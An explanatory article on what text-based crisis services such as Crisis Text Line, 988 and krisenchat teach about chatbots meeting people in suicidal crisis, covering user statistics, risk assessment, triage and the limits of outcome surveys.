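# What text-based crisis services teach about deploying AI in emergencies

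## How text crisis services work, and why AI systems now meet the same people

A text-based crisis service lets people in danger or acute distress contact a trained person for free by text message or web chat. Services usually call the people who write in "texters" and the volunteers or paid workers who answer them "crisis counsellors". Some of these services have run for more than a decade. More recently, people in danger or distress have also begun writing to general-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were not built as crisis services. The companies behind these chatbots now face problems that crisis services have worked on for years: how to tell that someone is in danger, what to write back, when to bring in another person, and how to find out afterwards whether the response helped.

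### The services and the people who write to them

Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit founded in 2013, provides support only in writing. Its counsellors are supervised volunteers. Crisis Text Line (2026) reports more than 1.5 million conversations in 2025, and over 12 million in the United States since its launch. Including its affiliates in Canada, Britain and Ireland, the total is more than 17 million.

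The 988 Lifeline, the US national crisis network, is bigger than Crisis Text Line and mostly a telephone service. It opened in July 2022 and takes calls, texts and web chats through the number 988. Independent local centres answer them, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) gives a total of more than 23 million contacts since launch, including over 15 million calls, 4 million texts and 3 million chats. In July 2025, by GAO's monthly count, about 213,000 of 673,000 contacts were texts or chats, a little under a third. Crisis Text Line has belonged to the 988 network since 2022, so their totals may overlap.

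People who call or text 988 can also choose the Veterans Crisis Line, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs runs by phone, chat and text. It answered between 89% and 99% of contacts in each month of fiscal 2025, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026).

Outside the United States, the charity Mental Health Innovations runs Shout in Britain, and the youth organisation spunout runs Text About It in Ireland. The Irish service is small, with 135 conversations a day according to spunout's *250,000 Conversations* (2026). Both services use technology from Crisis Text Line, so a finding that holds in all three is weaker confirmation than it would be from three unrelated services. Germany's krisenchat developed separately. It answers children and young adults over WhatsApp and SMS, and its volunteers have a professional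 background in health or social work.

Of Crisis Text Line's US texters, 45% were under 18 and 47% identified as LGBTQ+, according to figures the service compiled up to early 2024. Asked why they texted, 47% said they were more comfortable texting than talking about private matters, and 34% said they were too embarrassed to talk to someone. Texting is also silent, which matters to a teenager in a classroom or a shared bedroom. Among the texters, 65% had nobody else to talk to, and only 32% had access to professional support. Rural texters account for an estimated 12% of the service's volume, and Crisis Text Line's *Understanding Rural America* (2026) reports that most of them text because they have no other resource.

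Boys and men make up fewer than 20% of texters in Crisis Text Line's *Exploring Mental Health Trends Among Boys and Men* (2026). *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* (Kohls, Guenthner and colleagues, 2022) studied 6,962 people who wrote to the German service krisenchat between May 2020 and July 2021. Among those with suicidal thoughts who gave their gender, 13% were male, whereas 75% of Germans aged 10 to 25 who died by suicide in 2020 were male. A service can therefore learn from its conversations about the people who write to it, but few of them belong to the group most likely to die by suicide.

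Suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of killing oneself with or without a plan, came up with about one in five krisenchat users. Crisis Text Line reports it in about the same share of its conversations. The rest concern relationships, anxiety, bullying, loneliness, abuse and other problems. Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends* (2026) reports, however, that suicide was the issue under-18s discussed most in 2025. Most studies of text services concern suicidal crises in the United States, Canada and Europe. People also contact these services about medical emergencies, domestic abuse and disasters, but researchers have studied these much less, and a lesson about suicide risk may not apply to someone in danger from another person in the house.

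### One conversation from first message to survey

Services differ in detail but follow a similar order. A person texts a keyword (HELLO to 741741, for Crisis Text Line) or opens a chat window. An automatic reply confirms that the message arrived and usually asks for a brief description of what is wrong. The service uses that description for triage, sorting people by urgency to decide who gets an answer first and how.

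Then the person waits. According to the *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* of SAMHSA, the federal agency responsible for the Lifeline, people who contact 988 first select the Veterans Crisis Line, a Spanish-language service or a centre in their own state. Waiting time is measured from when the system has routed the contact. If no local centre answers within a set time, the contact goes to a national backup. SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* (2024) shows that average waits in early 2024 were under a minute on every channel for a 988 subnetwork that served LGBTQI+ people. Across the whole network, GAO found that answer rates and waiting times for texts and chats fluctuated, while the answer rate for calls rose. SAMHSA's goal was for local centres to answer more than 90% of texts and chats by September 2026.

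After picking up a conversation, the counsellor first builds rapport by giving a name, responding to what the person has written and letting them explain. At krisenchat, this means listening, calming and comforting before the two start working on the problem together. Replies may be slow, partly because a counsellor may be handling more than one conversation at once, a practice known as concurrency.

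During this exchange, the counsellor asks directly about suicide. Crisis Text Line does so in every conversation, using what it calls a "ladder-up" assessment. The counsellor first asks whether the person has thoughts of suicide. If so, the counsellor asks whether they have a plan, then whether they have access to the means, then whether they intend to act soon. If all four are true, the person is judged to be at imminent risk, which in this field means they may act on suicidal intent within hours. About 3% of conversations reach that level of risk. A krisenchat counsellor who encounters acute suicidal tendencies discusses what to do next with a team of doctors, psychotherapists, psychologists and social workers who are on call day and night.

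For most people the conversation moves towards a safety plan, a short agreed list of steps, contacts and ways to make their surroundings safer until the crisis passes. It might begin with something the person can do alone and end with whom to ring if that fails. In a federal survey of 437 adults who had used 988, summarised by The Pew Charitable Trusts, two-thirds of callers said they had worked on a plan with their counsellor. A counsellor may also arrange a warm handover, staying with the person until another human has taken over. In rare cases the service resorts to active rescue, sending emergency services to a person at imminent risk, with or without consent.

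All this takes longer in writing than by voice. In the same early-2024 SAMHSA figures, calls averaged 12 minutes, while contacts on the two written channels averaged 31 and 50 minutes. Kohls and colleagues found that users with suicidal ideation sent about 29 messages per session, against 23 for other users, and that each message was slightly shorter, at around 15 words. They also came back more, averaging six sessions against three, though the spread was very wide and one person in the sample had 141 sessions. A suicidal crisis in text therefore tends to come in many short messages, often from someone who has used the service before.

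The counsellor closes by checking how the person feels and what they will do next, and a survey follows. krisenchat sends its survey six hours later, and only to people whose chats had at least 30 messages and whom the psychological team did not consider at risk of child welfare endangerment. Its ratings therefore exclude short conversations and some of the most endangered children. Shout's survey is optional and anonymous. Mental Health Innovations' *Listening to Shout user feedback at scale* draws on close to 40,000 written comments from 2024 and 2025. Most texters found the conversation helpful and credited the volunteer's kindness, the space to think, and prompt replies. Dissatisfied texters complained of long waits, abrupt endings and conversations that felt robotic even though a human was writing the replies.

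### How many people bring a crisis to a chatbot

The most direct estimate comes from OpenAI's own traffic. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It separately estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

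Crisis Text Line's 1.5 million conversations in 2025 come to about 29,000 a week. If a fifth of them involve suicidal thoughts, that is about 6,000. At OpenAI's rate, a chatbot with four million weekly users would have about that many suicidal users each week, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of weekly users. This is a rough comparison of conversations with people, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

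The 0.15% figure is less certain than it appears. OpenAI called it an initial analysis, warned that it might change materially, and gave no margin of error. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms relative to true ones. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users are in this state, and a detector finds 135 of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag about 100 people by mistake, so more than four in ten of its alarms will be false. A small change in the detector's threshold moves the estimate a lot in either direction. The figure also dates from October 2025 and covers only one company.

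McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice at some time, equivalent to roughly 8 million people nationwide, and over 40% of those did so at least monthly. The share was 13.1% in the team's earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, conducted in February and March 2025, though a slight change in wording may explain part of the rise. The Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* reports that 25% of nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales had used AI chatbots for this purpose in the past year.

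The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 16% of US adults, and 28% of those under 30, had turned to AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a lower figure for emotional support, with one in ten adults ever using chatbots for it. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share among adults under 30 at one in five. KFF's 16% includes people who looked up symptoms or compared treatments. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns, as one would with a companion, the share was 9%, close to Pew's one in ten.

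None of these surveys measured crisis. McBain and colleagues asked about feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, as most teenagers do in most months. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* that the rate at which people intend to seek such help is unknown, and their own study had 58 participants. So there is a good estimate of how many people take distress to a chatbot, an uncertain estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, and little data on people whose distress falls between those levels.

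None of these surveys tracked whether the same individuals use both chatbots and crisis text lines, so the case that they are the same people rests on similarities between the two groups, some of them strong. Both groups skew young and female. In McBain and colleagues' data, girls and young women had about twice the odds of using a chatbot this way, so chatbots do not obviously reach the boys whom crisis lines miss. The motives overlap too. Among adults who used AI for any health question, 65% told KFF that wanting quick information or support was a major reason, and 36% cited the comfort of looking things up privately. Ipsos' *Americans overwhelmingly support 988 Lifeline funding* (2026) lists fear of being charged and fear that police will come to the door among the reasons people avoid 988, and a chatbot may seem safer on both counts.

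The two groups are less alike in their access to care. Most texters to Crisis Text Line lack professional support, whereas young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have used a chatbot for it. Some people use a chatbot in addition to care, but their clinicians may not know. Of the young users in the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% had told nobody about their chatbot use, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult. The woman in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), who died at 29, had a therapist, attentive parents and a best friend, but confided her suicidal thoughts to none of them.

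### Where a chatbot differs from a crisis service

Among young people who seek support from chatbots, 69% use all-purpose ones that weren't designed for it, according to a survey covered in MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026). The table compares an all-purpose chatbot, in its ordinary form, with a text-based crisis service.

| | Text-based crisis service | General-purpose chatbot |
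|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Under a minute to much longer, depending on demand | Seconds, at any hour |
| Memory | Often a new counsellor each time; access to earlier contacts varies | Keeps the current conversation; some products carry over notes from earlier ones |
| Length of contact | Often half an hour to an hour, with a deliberate ending | No set end; may continue for months |
| Human presence | A trained counsellor, with senior staff to consult | Normally none |
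| Duty to act | Procedures that run up to sending emergency services | Largely company policy; the usual step is to suggest a helpline |
| Commercial interest | Free to the texter; donations and public money pay | The company earns money from the product and gains from continued use |

A chatbot that someone has written to for weeks could, in principle, notice a decline that a counsellor meeting a stranger for 40 minutes would miss. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", notes on earlier signs of risk that help ChatGPT respond when danger becomes clear only over time. But OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the settings where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. Crisis counsellors rarely have to stay consistent for that long, so the services' experience offers little guidance on this problem.

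Text-based crisis services teach a good deal about the duty to act. A counsellor who learns that a person has a plan, the means and an intention to act tonight can consult a colleague while the conversation continues. A chatbot that responds with a helpline number leaves the person to contact another service, wait in a queue and explain everything again.

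## Judging whether a crisis conversation helps

Crisis services usually judge their conversations by asking people right afterward whether the conversation helped. This method is cheap, but it misses everyone who doesn't reply and doesn't show what happens in the following days. Researchers have also interviewed people weeks later, listened in on calls, and compared deaths before and after a service expanded. The results do not always agree, which matters to an AI company choosing how to test whether its chatbot helps people in crisis.

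### What texters told Crisis Text Line

*Crisis text-line interventions* (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) analysed a year of Crisis Text Line surveys, from October 2017 to October 2018, and the reports that counsellors filed after each conversation. That year, 380,850 different people texted for help for themselves and exchanged at least ten messages. Of these, 85,877 (22.5%) answered at least the first survey question, which asked whether the conversation was helpful. Of those who answered, 74,289 (86.5%) said yes.

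Respondents also reported how their feelings had changed, and these results were more modest. By the end, 37.8% felt more hopeful, 39.5% less overwhelmed and 27.6% less depressed. About 6% felt worse on each measure.

The researchers looked at changes in suicidal feelings only among the 19,718 people whose counsellor had recorded suicidal thoughts. Of these, 46.1% reported feeling less suicidal, 25.3% the same and 5.1% more suicidal. The other 23.5% skipped the question. Without them, the shares are 60%, 33% and 7%. About nine people reported improvement for every one who reported getting worse. According to the paper's abstract, "nearly 90%" of suicidal texters found the conversation helpful, but the 86.5% in the results covers everyone who answered, and only 23% of them were suicidal.

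Crisis Text Line sends no survey after an active rescue, so the survey results omit some of the people in greatest danger. It also withheld surveys from conversations of fewer than ten messages, reasoning that those texters had not really engaged. Some of them may have left because the first replies put them off. A similar survey of chatbot users would miss someone who reads a helpline number and closes the window.

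The service worked least well for the people who used it most. Among suicidal texters with a single conversation that year, 3.9% felt more suicidal at the end, compared with 6.8% of those with two to ten conversations and 10.3% of those with more than ten. People with severe, lasting problems have more reason to keep texting, so repeated texting did not necessarily harm them. In the interview study *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young adults who had texted such services several times described them as "hit or miss".

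Asking only whether the conversation was helpful would have suggested that Crisis Text Line served children best. Children aged 13 or under were more likely than texters aged 14 to 24 to call the conversation helpful, but among suicidal texters, the younger group had 56% higher odds of reporting that they felt more suicidal afterwards.

Nothing else in the survey went with a good rating as closely as the counsellor's perceived concern. Among texters who strongly agreed that their counsellor was "genuinely concerned" for their well-being, 98.1% found the conversation helpful, against 14.5% of those who strongly disagreed. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that texters who agreed had nearly 24 times the odds of calling the conversation helpful. (The odds are the number who said yes divided by the number who said no.)

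This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same person answered both questions within minutes. Someone who feels better is likely to think well of the counsellor, whatever caused the improvement. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) describes somewhat better evidence, from a study in which observers, not callers, rated 1,431 calls to a US crisis network. There too, a supportive approach and good contact were associated with improvement in the caller's mood. So concern probably matters, though by much less than a factor of 24. Chatbots are harder to judge this way, because a language model can easily produce concerned wording in every reply. It could score well on this question without doing anything else that a good counsellor does.

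### The texters who did not answer

More than three-quarters of the texters in the study, 294,973 people, did not answer the survey. If a share *q* of them found the conversation helpful, the true share for all texters is

(74,289 + 294,973 × *q*) ÷ 380,850.

The share of all texters who found the conversation helpful would be 19.5% if none of the non-answerers did and 97% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey answers alone cannot narrow the range. The share would be a majority if at least about 39% of the non-answerers found the conversation helpful, and about 71% if two-thirds of them did.

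The usual margin of error doesn't reflect this problem. With 85,877 answers, random error in the 86.5% is only about 0.2 percentage points either way. Collecting more answers by the same method would shrink that margin but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about people who don't answer. Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) gives a figure of 87% from more than 450,000 texters over seven years. The result is evidently stable, but that doesn't rule out bias, because the same kinds of people may skip the survey each year.

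Gould and colleagues tested for this. They estimated how likely each texter was to answer the survey, using 237 variables from counsellors' reports, records such as the time of day and the number of messages, and counts of word sequences in the conversations. They then gave more weight to respondents of types that rarely answer. If one in ten people of a certain type answer, each of those respondents counts as ten. The weighted and unweighted figures for the texters' characteristics were very close, so the researchers reported unweighted results.

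That is a serious check, and it makes the bottom of the range look implausible, because the people who answered resembled the others in what the records contain. The records only partly capture how people felt on leaving the conversation, though the word counts may reflect some of it, since people who feel relieved often say thank you. The researchers accept that unmeasured differences could still bias the result. Crisis Text Line part-funded the study and employed one of its authors, and three other authors, including the lead author, were unpaid members of its advisory boards.

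Another check is to ask the counsellors. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca* (Côté and Lane, 2024) reports that 82.6% of the 259 suicidal users who answered a survey felt better, calmer or more relaxed after using the Quebec service. Counsellors judged 4,573 conversations and thought the user felt better in 56% of them, but were not sure in 34%. The groups differ, because the counsellors' figures include people who were not suicidal themselves. Still, the figures suggest that survey answers alone may make a service look better than its staff think it is, and that staff often cannot tell from the conversation how the person is.

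### Comparing one service with another

Gould and a different group of colleagues had earlier evaluated the Lifeline's web chat service, using 13,130 pairs of surveys completed before and after a chat. The Crisis Text Line researchers designed their study to match that evaluation.

| | Crisis Text Line (text) | Lifeline (chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Users with suicidal thoughts | 23% | almost 84% |
| Found the conversation helpful | 86.5% | 66.8% |
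| More hopeful | 37.8% | 31.5% |
| Less depressed | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Less overwhelmed | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Less suicidal, among suicidal users | 46.1% | 45% |

Crisis Text Line scores 20 points higher on helpfulness but only slightly higher on most other measures. Gould and colleagues suggest that the much higher share of suicidal people among chat users might partly explain their less favourable views. It probably explains only a small part of the gap. Within Crisis Text Line, the odds of calling the conversation helpful were 0.74 times as high for texters with a suicide plan as for texters without suicidal thoughts. Applied to a starting rate of about 87%, that gives 83%, still far above the chat users' 66.8%. The 0.74 is adjusted for depression and perceived concern, among other things, so the unadjusted difference could be larger, but hardly large enough to explain the gap. Differences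 in who answered, how the surveys worked or the services themselves must account for the rest. A chatbot company comparing its own user ratings with either column would have the same problem, and its users would differ even more.

Reviews of the wider research differ on how strong the evidence is. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 studies of easily accessible services for suicidal adults, seven of them text-based, but does not include the Crisis Text Line evaluation. It describes the evidence for phone and text lines as robust because studies repeatedly found less distress and less suicidal thinking after contact. Most of the studies measured this immediately afterwards, and the text studies came from only three countries.

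Hoffberg and colleagues, who covered research up to May 2018, rated the evidence as weak. Of their 33 studies, 80% had a high risk of bias, only two were randomised trials, and none examined texting. The reviews differ partly because Spahn and colleagues did not formally grade the quality of the studies they included. The reviews also give different accounts of a study of 526 chats on the Dutch service 113. Spahn and colleagues report overall positive effects, while Hoffberg and colleagues note that raters who read the chat logs thought 20.2% of users seemed to feel better and 33.1% did not, and that a rating of change in suicidal ambivalence was missing for 64%.

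The more cautious reading seems right. Most of these studies compare people with themselves an hour earlier, and their agreement counts for less because they share this weakness. People tend to contact a crisis service when they feel at their worst, so some would feel better an hour later anyway. In *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022) found that people improved after chats on the Dutch service whichever of two approaches the counsellors used. This could mean that both approaches helped or that people would have recovered regardless. Not everyone who seeks support feels better afterwards, though. On a moderated forum where suicidal people wrote to each other, which Spahn and colleagues also reviewed, 35% felt better, 53% felt no different and 12% felt worse.

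### Two weeks after the call

Learning what happens after a crisis conversation requires contacting people again. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they called the Lifeline. The previous section discussed the same callers' answers on safety plans. They called in 2020 and 2021, before the number changed to 988, and they spoke rather than texted.

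Of these callers, 97.7% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a lot or a little. Yet 40.8% had again thought about killing themselves since the call. These results are compatible, because a call can get someone through a night without resolving what led them to call. But only the last result concerns something callers could directly observe, since they can't know what they would have done if nobody had answered.

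Favourable answers were also so common that they were much less useful. Only seven people said the call had not stopped them at all, and only three said it had made things a little worse, so the researchers could not study what goes wrong in a bad call. The ratings also did not identify the people who were still in trouble. Callers who had been most likely to act on their suicidal thoughts rated the call about as highly as everyone else, but 51.6% of them had suicidal thoughts again, compared with 27.9% of those who had not been at all likely to act. An AI company that relied on ratings would have no warning that the first group was more likely to have suicidal thoughts again.

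The interviews offer some support for the idea that the counsellor's conduct affects callers after the call ends. Callers who rated the counsellor higher on connecting with them, solving problems together and attending to their safety were less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call. This is better evidence than a link between two kinds of satisfaction, but it still depends on the caller's memory, and someone who has had a good fortnight may remember the call more favourably.

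The sample over-represented calls that had gone reasonably well. Counsellors asked for permission only at the end of a completed call, which excluded anyone who hung up in anger, and they never asked when emergency services were needed. They approached 1,169 people, of whom 900 agreed. The researchers picked 642 of them, mostly at random within each centre, and reached 437 who were eligible and willing.

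### Deaths since 988 opened

The strongest claim for crisis lines is based on death records. In April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena published a research letter in *JAMA* on suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) gives its main figures. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the trend and seasonal pattern in suicides from 1999 until 988 launched in July 2022. The model projected 39,901 suicides from the launch to the end of 2024, but the actual number was 35,529, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer. Shastri's Associated Press report, *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026), wrongly gives the ages as 15 to 23.

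Deaths might have fallen for reasons unrelated to 988, so the researchers made several comparisons. Suicides in this age group were 18.2% below projection in the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146%), and 10.6% below in the ten where they rose least (by 24%). Among people over 65, who use the line less, suicides were 4.5% below projection. Deaths from cancer, which a crisis line should not affect, showed no significant change. In England, where there was no comparable launch, young people's suicides did not fall in the same way. Leaving the pandemic years out of the model made little difference to the results.

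Together these make it more likely that 988 prevented some deaths, but they also suggest that it did not account for the whole 11%. A straight line through the two groups of states gives a fall of about 9% in a state where calls did not rise. That estimate is crude because the line rests on only two points, and the new number may have helped in ways that call volume does not capture. But if extra calls were the main cause, it is odd that the fall was so large in states with so few of them. The fall among older people likewise suggests either a wider decline in suicide or a projection that was somewhat too high. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher who was not involved in the study, makes the related objection that states that took up 988 most may also have been investing more in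 other kinds of suicide prevention.

The study gives even less information about texting. The researchers ranked states by answered calls and left out texts and chats, which made up almost a third of contacts by 2025. Federal money, a three-digit number and wider publicity arrived everywhere at about the same time and affected every channel. Death records do not show whether the person had ever contacted 988, let alone how. These data therefore can't show whether texting contributed a large part of any benefit or almost none.

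### Why trials are rare, and what researchers do instead

Much of this could be settled by a randomised trial that assigned people by chance to a conversation or to none and compared what happened to them. But nobody would defend withholding a conversation from someone who may die that night. A service that doesn't know who its users are also cannot check on them six months later.

Suicide is also rare, even among people who contact crisis lines, so trials that count deaths need very many participants. Suppose 86 in every 100,000 participants would die by suicide within a year, about the rate among older men in a Hong Kong helpline study that Hoffberg and colleagues describe. Suppose also that a better response would prevent a fifth of those deaths. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 400,000 people in each group.

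Some study designs can test a change without withholding help from callers. A service often cannot introduce something new at every centre at once, so researchers can randomise the order and use the centres still waiting as a comparison. The US Lifeline did this with a counsellor training programme, and observers listened to 1,507 calls and rated how callers changed. A staggered roll-out like this can show whether one way of answering is better than another, but not whether callers do better than they would with no answer at all.

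Researchers can also randomise an invitation. A Dutch team, whose trial Spahn and colleagues include, worked with 772 visitors to the 113 website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little inclination to contact the helpline. Some were randomly assigned a short intervention about whatever was holding them back, and the others received a standard message. Everyone could still contact the helpline. The intervention did not increase use of the link to the helpline, which 33.1% of the first group used, compared with 35.7% of the others. If it had, researchers could have compared the two groups later to estimate what the extra contact achieved.

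Researchers can follow people for longer, and without relying on their memories, by linking records. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study that matched Veterans Crisis Line calls to medical files for 13,444 callers who had been referred to care. Within a week, 91% of those already known to the veterans' health system had attended in person, as had 71% of those new to it. The researchers could match these records only because one organisation ran both the crisis line and the health system.

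The Hong Kong study matched helpline users to coroners' records and was the only one of the 33 that Hoffberg and colleagues rated as having a low risk of bias. Older people who had used the helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of the general older population. This is more likely to be because people at high risk use helplines than because the helpline caused deaths. Deaths among chatbot users who mention suicide would be just as easy to misread, and could make a chatbot look more harmful or more helpful than it is. A fair comparison needs people who were at similar risk and received a different response.

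### What an AI provider should measure

AI companies have some advantages over crisis lines here. Enough people in crisis use a large chatbot that its company could compare two versions of a response by random assignment, provided that clinicians consider both safe and nobody loses access to help. Many users have accounts, so the company could ask permission to contact them later. But companies have no good reason to trust the measures they already collect, such as thumbs-up ratings and return visits.

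A better starting point is to ask the same short question about distress or suicidal intent near the beginning and end of a conversation, as the Lifeline chat service did for distress. Intent at the end is especially worth measuring because, in an earlier study of Lifeline callers that Gould and colleagues cite, it was the best independent predictor of whether someone would be suicidal two to three weeks later. The company should publish the share of people who got worse separately from the average, and break it down by age and by how often people return. It should also report how many people never answered the question, and its total should include those who left after a message or two.

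Someone also has to read the conversations. Observers in the US study of 1,431 calls found that counsellors had not asked about suicidal thoughts in half of them, and that 15.6% fell below minimum standards of conduct. In two cases the researchers had to send help themselves because the counsellor had not. Satisfaction surveys are a poor way to find such omissions, because callers may not know that a question was missing. Trained reviewers could check a sample of chatbot conversations for the same failures, in addition to the benchmark tests that companies run before release. The unrated Dutch chats suggest that reviewers will be better at judging what the chatbot did than how the person felt.

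When a chatbot suggests a helpline, the outcome to measure is whether the person reached someone. Clicks on a link are a weak substitute because the person may give up in the queue. If the user agrees, the crisis service could confirm that it answered, without sharing anything about the conversation. About two weeks later, an interviewer could ask people who consented to follow-up whether suicidal thoughts had returned, whether they had attempted suicide, and whether they had seen a professional or told someone they trust. The last question matters more for chatbots than for crisis lines because many young users have told nobody that they use a chatbot for support.

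At Crisis Text Line, the people who came back most often were the most likely to leave a conversation feeling more suicidal. Return visits therefore need the most careful handling, even though most consumer products count them as success. A chatbot company that sees a suicidal user return every night should check whether that person is getting worse.

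## Recognising danger and deciding who comes first

A crisis service has to judge how much danger people are in while they wait, when it may have only an opening message or a few answers on a form to help it decide who gets the next free counsellor. It has to judge this again once a conversation starts, when the counsellor can ask questions. A chatbot answers everyone at once, so it has no queue to sort, but it has to find the few people in danger among a far larger number who want help with things like recipes and homework.

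### Asking about suicide in writing

Counsellors on the 988 network must ask about suicide in every contact, whatever the person came to talk about. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2023) gives a question about thoughts of suicide "in the past few days, including today". If the person says yes, the counsellor must assess their safety more fully.

Crisis Text Line's risk ladder covers suicidal thoughts, plan, means and timing. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026), a study of de-identified conversations from the service, specifies the timing step as whether the person means to act within 48 hours.

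Each question depends on the answer before it. People think about suicide before they plan it, and whether they have access to the means depends on what the plan involves. A time within the next two days is most alarming when the person also has a plan and the means to carry it out. In roughly four out of five conversations suicide is not an issue, so the counsellor can skip the remaining questions and return to whatever the person wrote about.

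According to Crisis Text Line (2020), an active rescue requires a yes to all four questions and a danger that can't be de-escalated. A supervisor judges whether the texter can still agree a safety plan.

One weakness of the ladder is that some people have already begun a suicide attempt by the time they write. Côté and Lane's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca* cites an analysis of 524 chats on the Dutch service 113, in which 20 people (3.8%) were attempting suicide when they made contact. A counsellor who starts at the bottom and works up could lose critical time with them. Dustin K. MacDonald, who writes about crisis-line practice, describes a different order, in which the counsellor checks for imminent risk as soon as the person confirms suicidal thoughts.

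Counsellors working by text also can't hear crying, slurred speech and other signs that a telephone counsellor listens for. A ten-minute silence in a chat may mean that a parent has walked in or that the person has lost consciousness. Côté and Lane cite studies suggesting that such difficulties lead counsellors to complete fewer risk assessments in text conversations.

Writing can leave some clues to danger. Low and colleagues found that texters whose conversations ended with a call to emergency services tended to write more, relative to their counsellor, than other suicidal texters. *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, based on transcripts from a text helpline, found that many young clients described clear and often highly detailed plans, while a smaller number wrote that they were about to act. A ladder that includes questions about plans suits these clients.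 But as the researchers point out, a helpline may hear mainly from young people who can hold off an impulse long enough to write to it.

Others say it indirectly. One client, quoted in the paper's title, said, "I'm scared of what I might do to myself". That sentence mentions neither death nor a plan, so a counsellor would have to ask a direct question to learn what the client meant.

### Who gets the next free counsellor

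The simplest rule is first come, first served. It requires no judgement about danger and does little harm when only two or three people are waiting. But if 20 people are waiting and a counsellor becomes free every two minutes, the last person in line waits 40 minutes. Moving that person to the front cuts their wait to two minutes and adds two minutes for each of the other 19. This is worthwhile if the service has picked the right person. However, reordering the queue adds no capacity, and if urgent cases keep arriving, someone with a low priority may never reach the front.

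Quebec's suicide.ca uses a screening form to decide who gets priority. After questions about age, gender and reason for contact, it asks anyone at risk of suicide, "Are you planning to attempt suicide in the coming minutes or hours?" Answering "yes" ends the form and gives the person priority, while anyone who answers "no" or "unsure" goes on to a five-question scale of suicidal thoughts. This order is close to the reverse of Crisis Text Line's ladder. It makes sense for a queue, because the service first needs to find out who can't wait.

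Of the 3,490 people who answered that question, 21% said yes, 28% were unsure and 52% said no. Among those who then completed the scale, 76% scored in its most severe band. A no to the question about the next few hours is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is seriously suicidal. When a fifth of the people waiting have priority, the service still has to decide which of them to answer first.

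Counsellors saw imminent danger, or an attempt in progress, in only 5.8% of the 1,783 conversations with available ratings. The gap between 21% and 5.8% suggests that an answer on a form and a judgement after a conversation measure different things. It doesn't mean that most of the yes answers were wrong, because some people may have calmed down before the counsellor filled in the report, and ratings were missing for most conversations.

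Services sometimes worry that a screening form will drive people away. The form at suicide.ca did, but the questions about suicide accounted for little of the loss. Between October 2020 and July 2021, 6,300 people answered the first question and only 2,711 (43%) finished. Most of those who dropped out did so at the end, when the form asked for a first name or an alias. More than half of the 5,825 people who saw that question didn't answer it. At most 475 people had left earlier, and only 4% left during the five-question scale. People who planned to attempt suicide within hours were no more likely than others to abandon the form.

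Côté and Lane suspect that even a request for an invented name made people feel less anonymous. The question also came last, so some people may have run out of patience. Either way, the finding supports asking about suicide early and leaving out whatever the counsellor can learn later. A chatbot company should be careful applying this, because everyone on suicide.ca had chosen to visit a suicide prevention site and would have expected questions about suicide.

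Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* reported in 2022 that Crisis Text Line used machine learning to identify keywords and sort messages by perceived urgency. This spares people from filling in a long form, but a first message may contain very little information, and someone who just writes "hey" could be in more danger than someone who writes three paragraphs.

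There is little public evidence of how well the ranking works. Crisis Text Line's *Research & Impact* lists peer-reviewed papers based on its data up to 2023, and none tests the ranking. Without such a test, a claim that the software puts the most endangered people first is promotional. A good test would compare each person's place in the queue with the risk a counsellor later found. It would also have to account for people who left while waiting, since the software may have made its worst mistakes with people no counsellor ever assessed.

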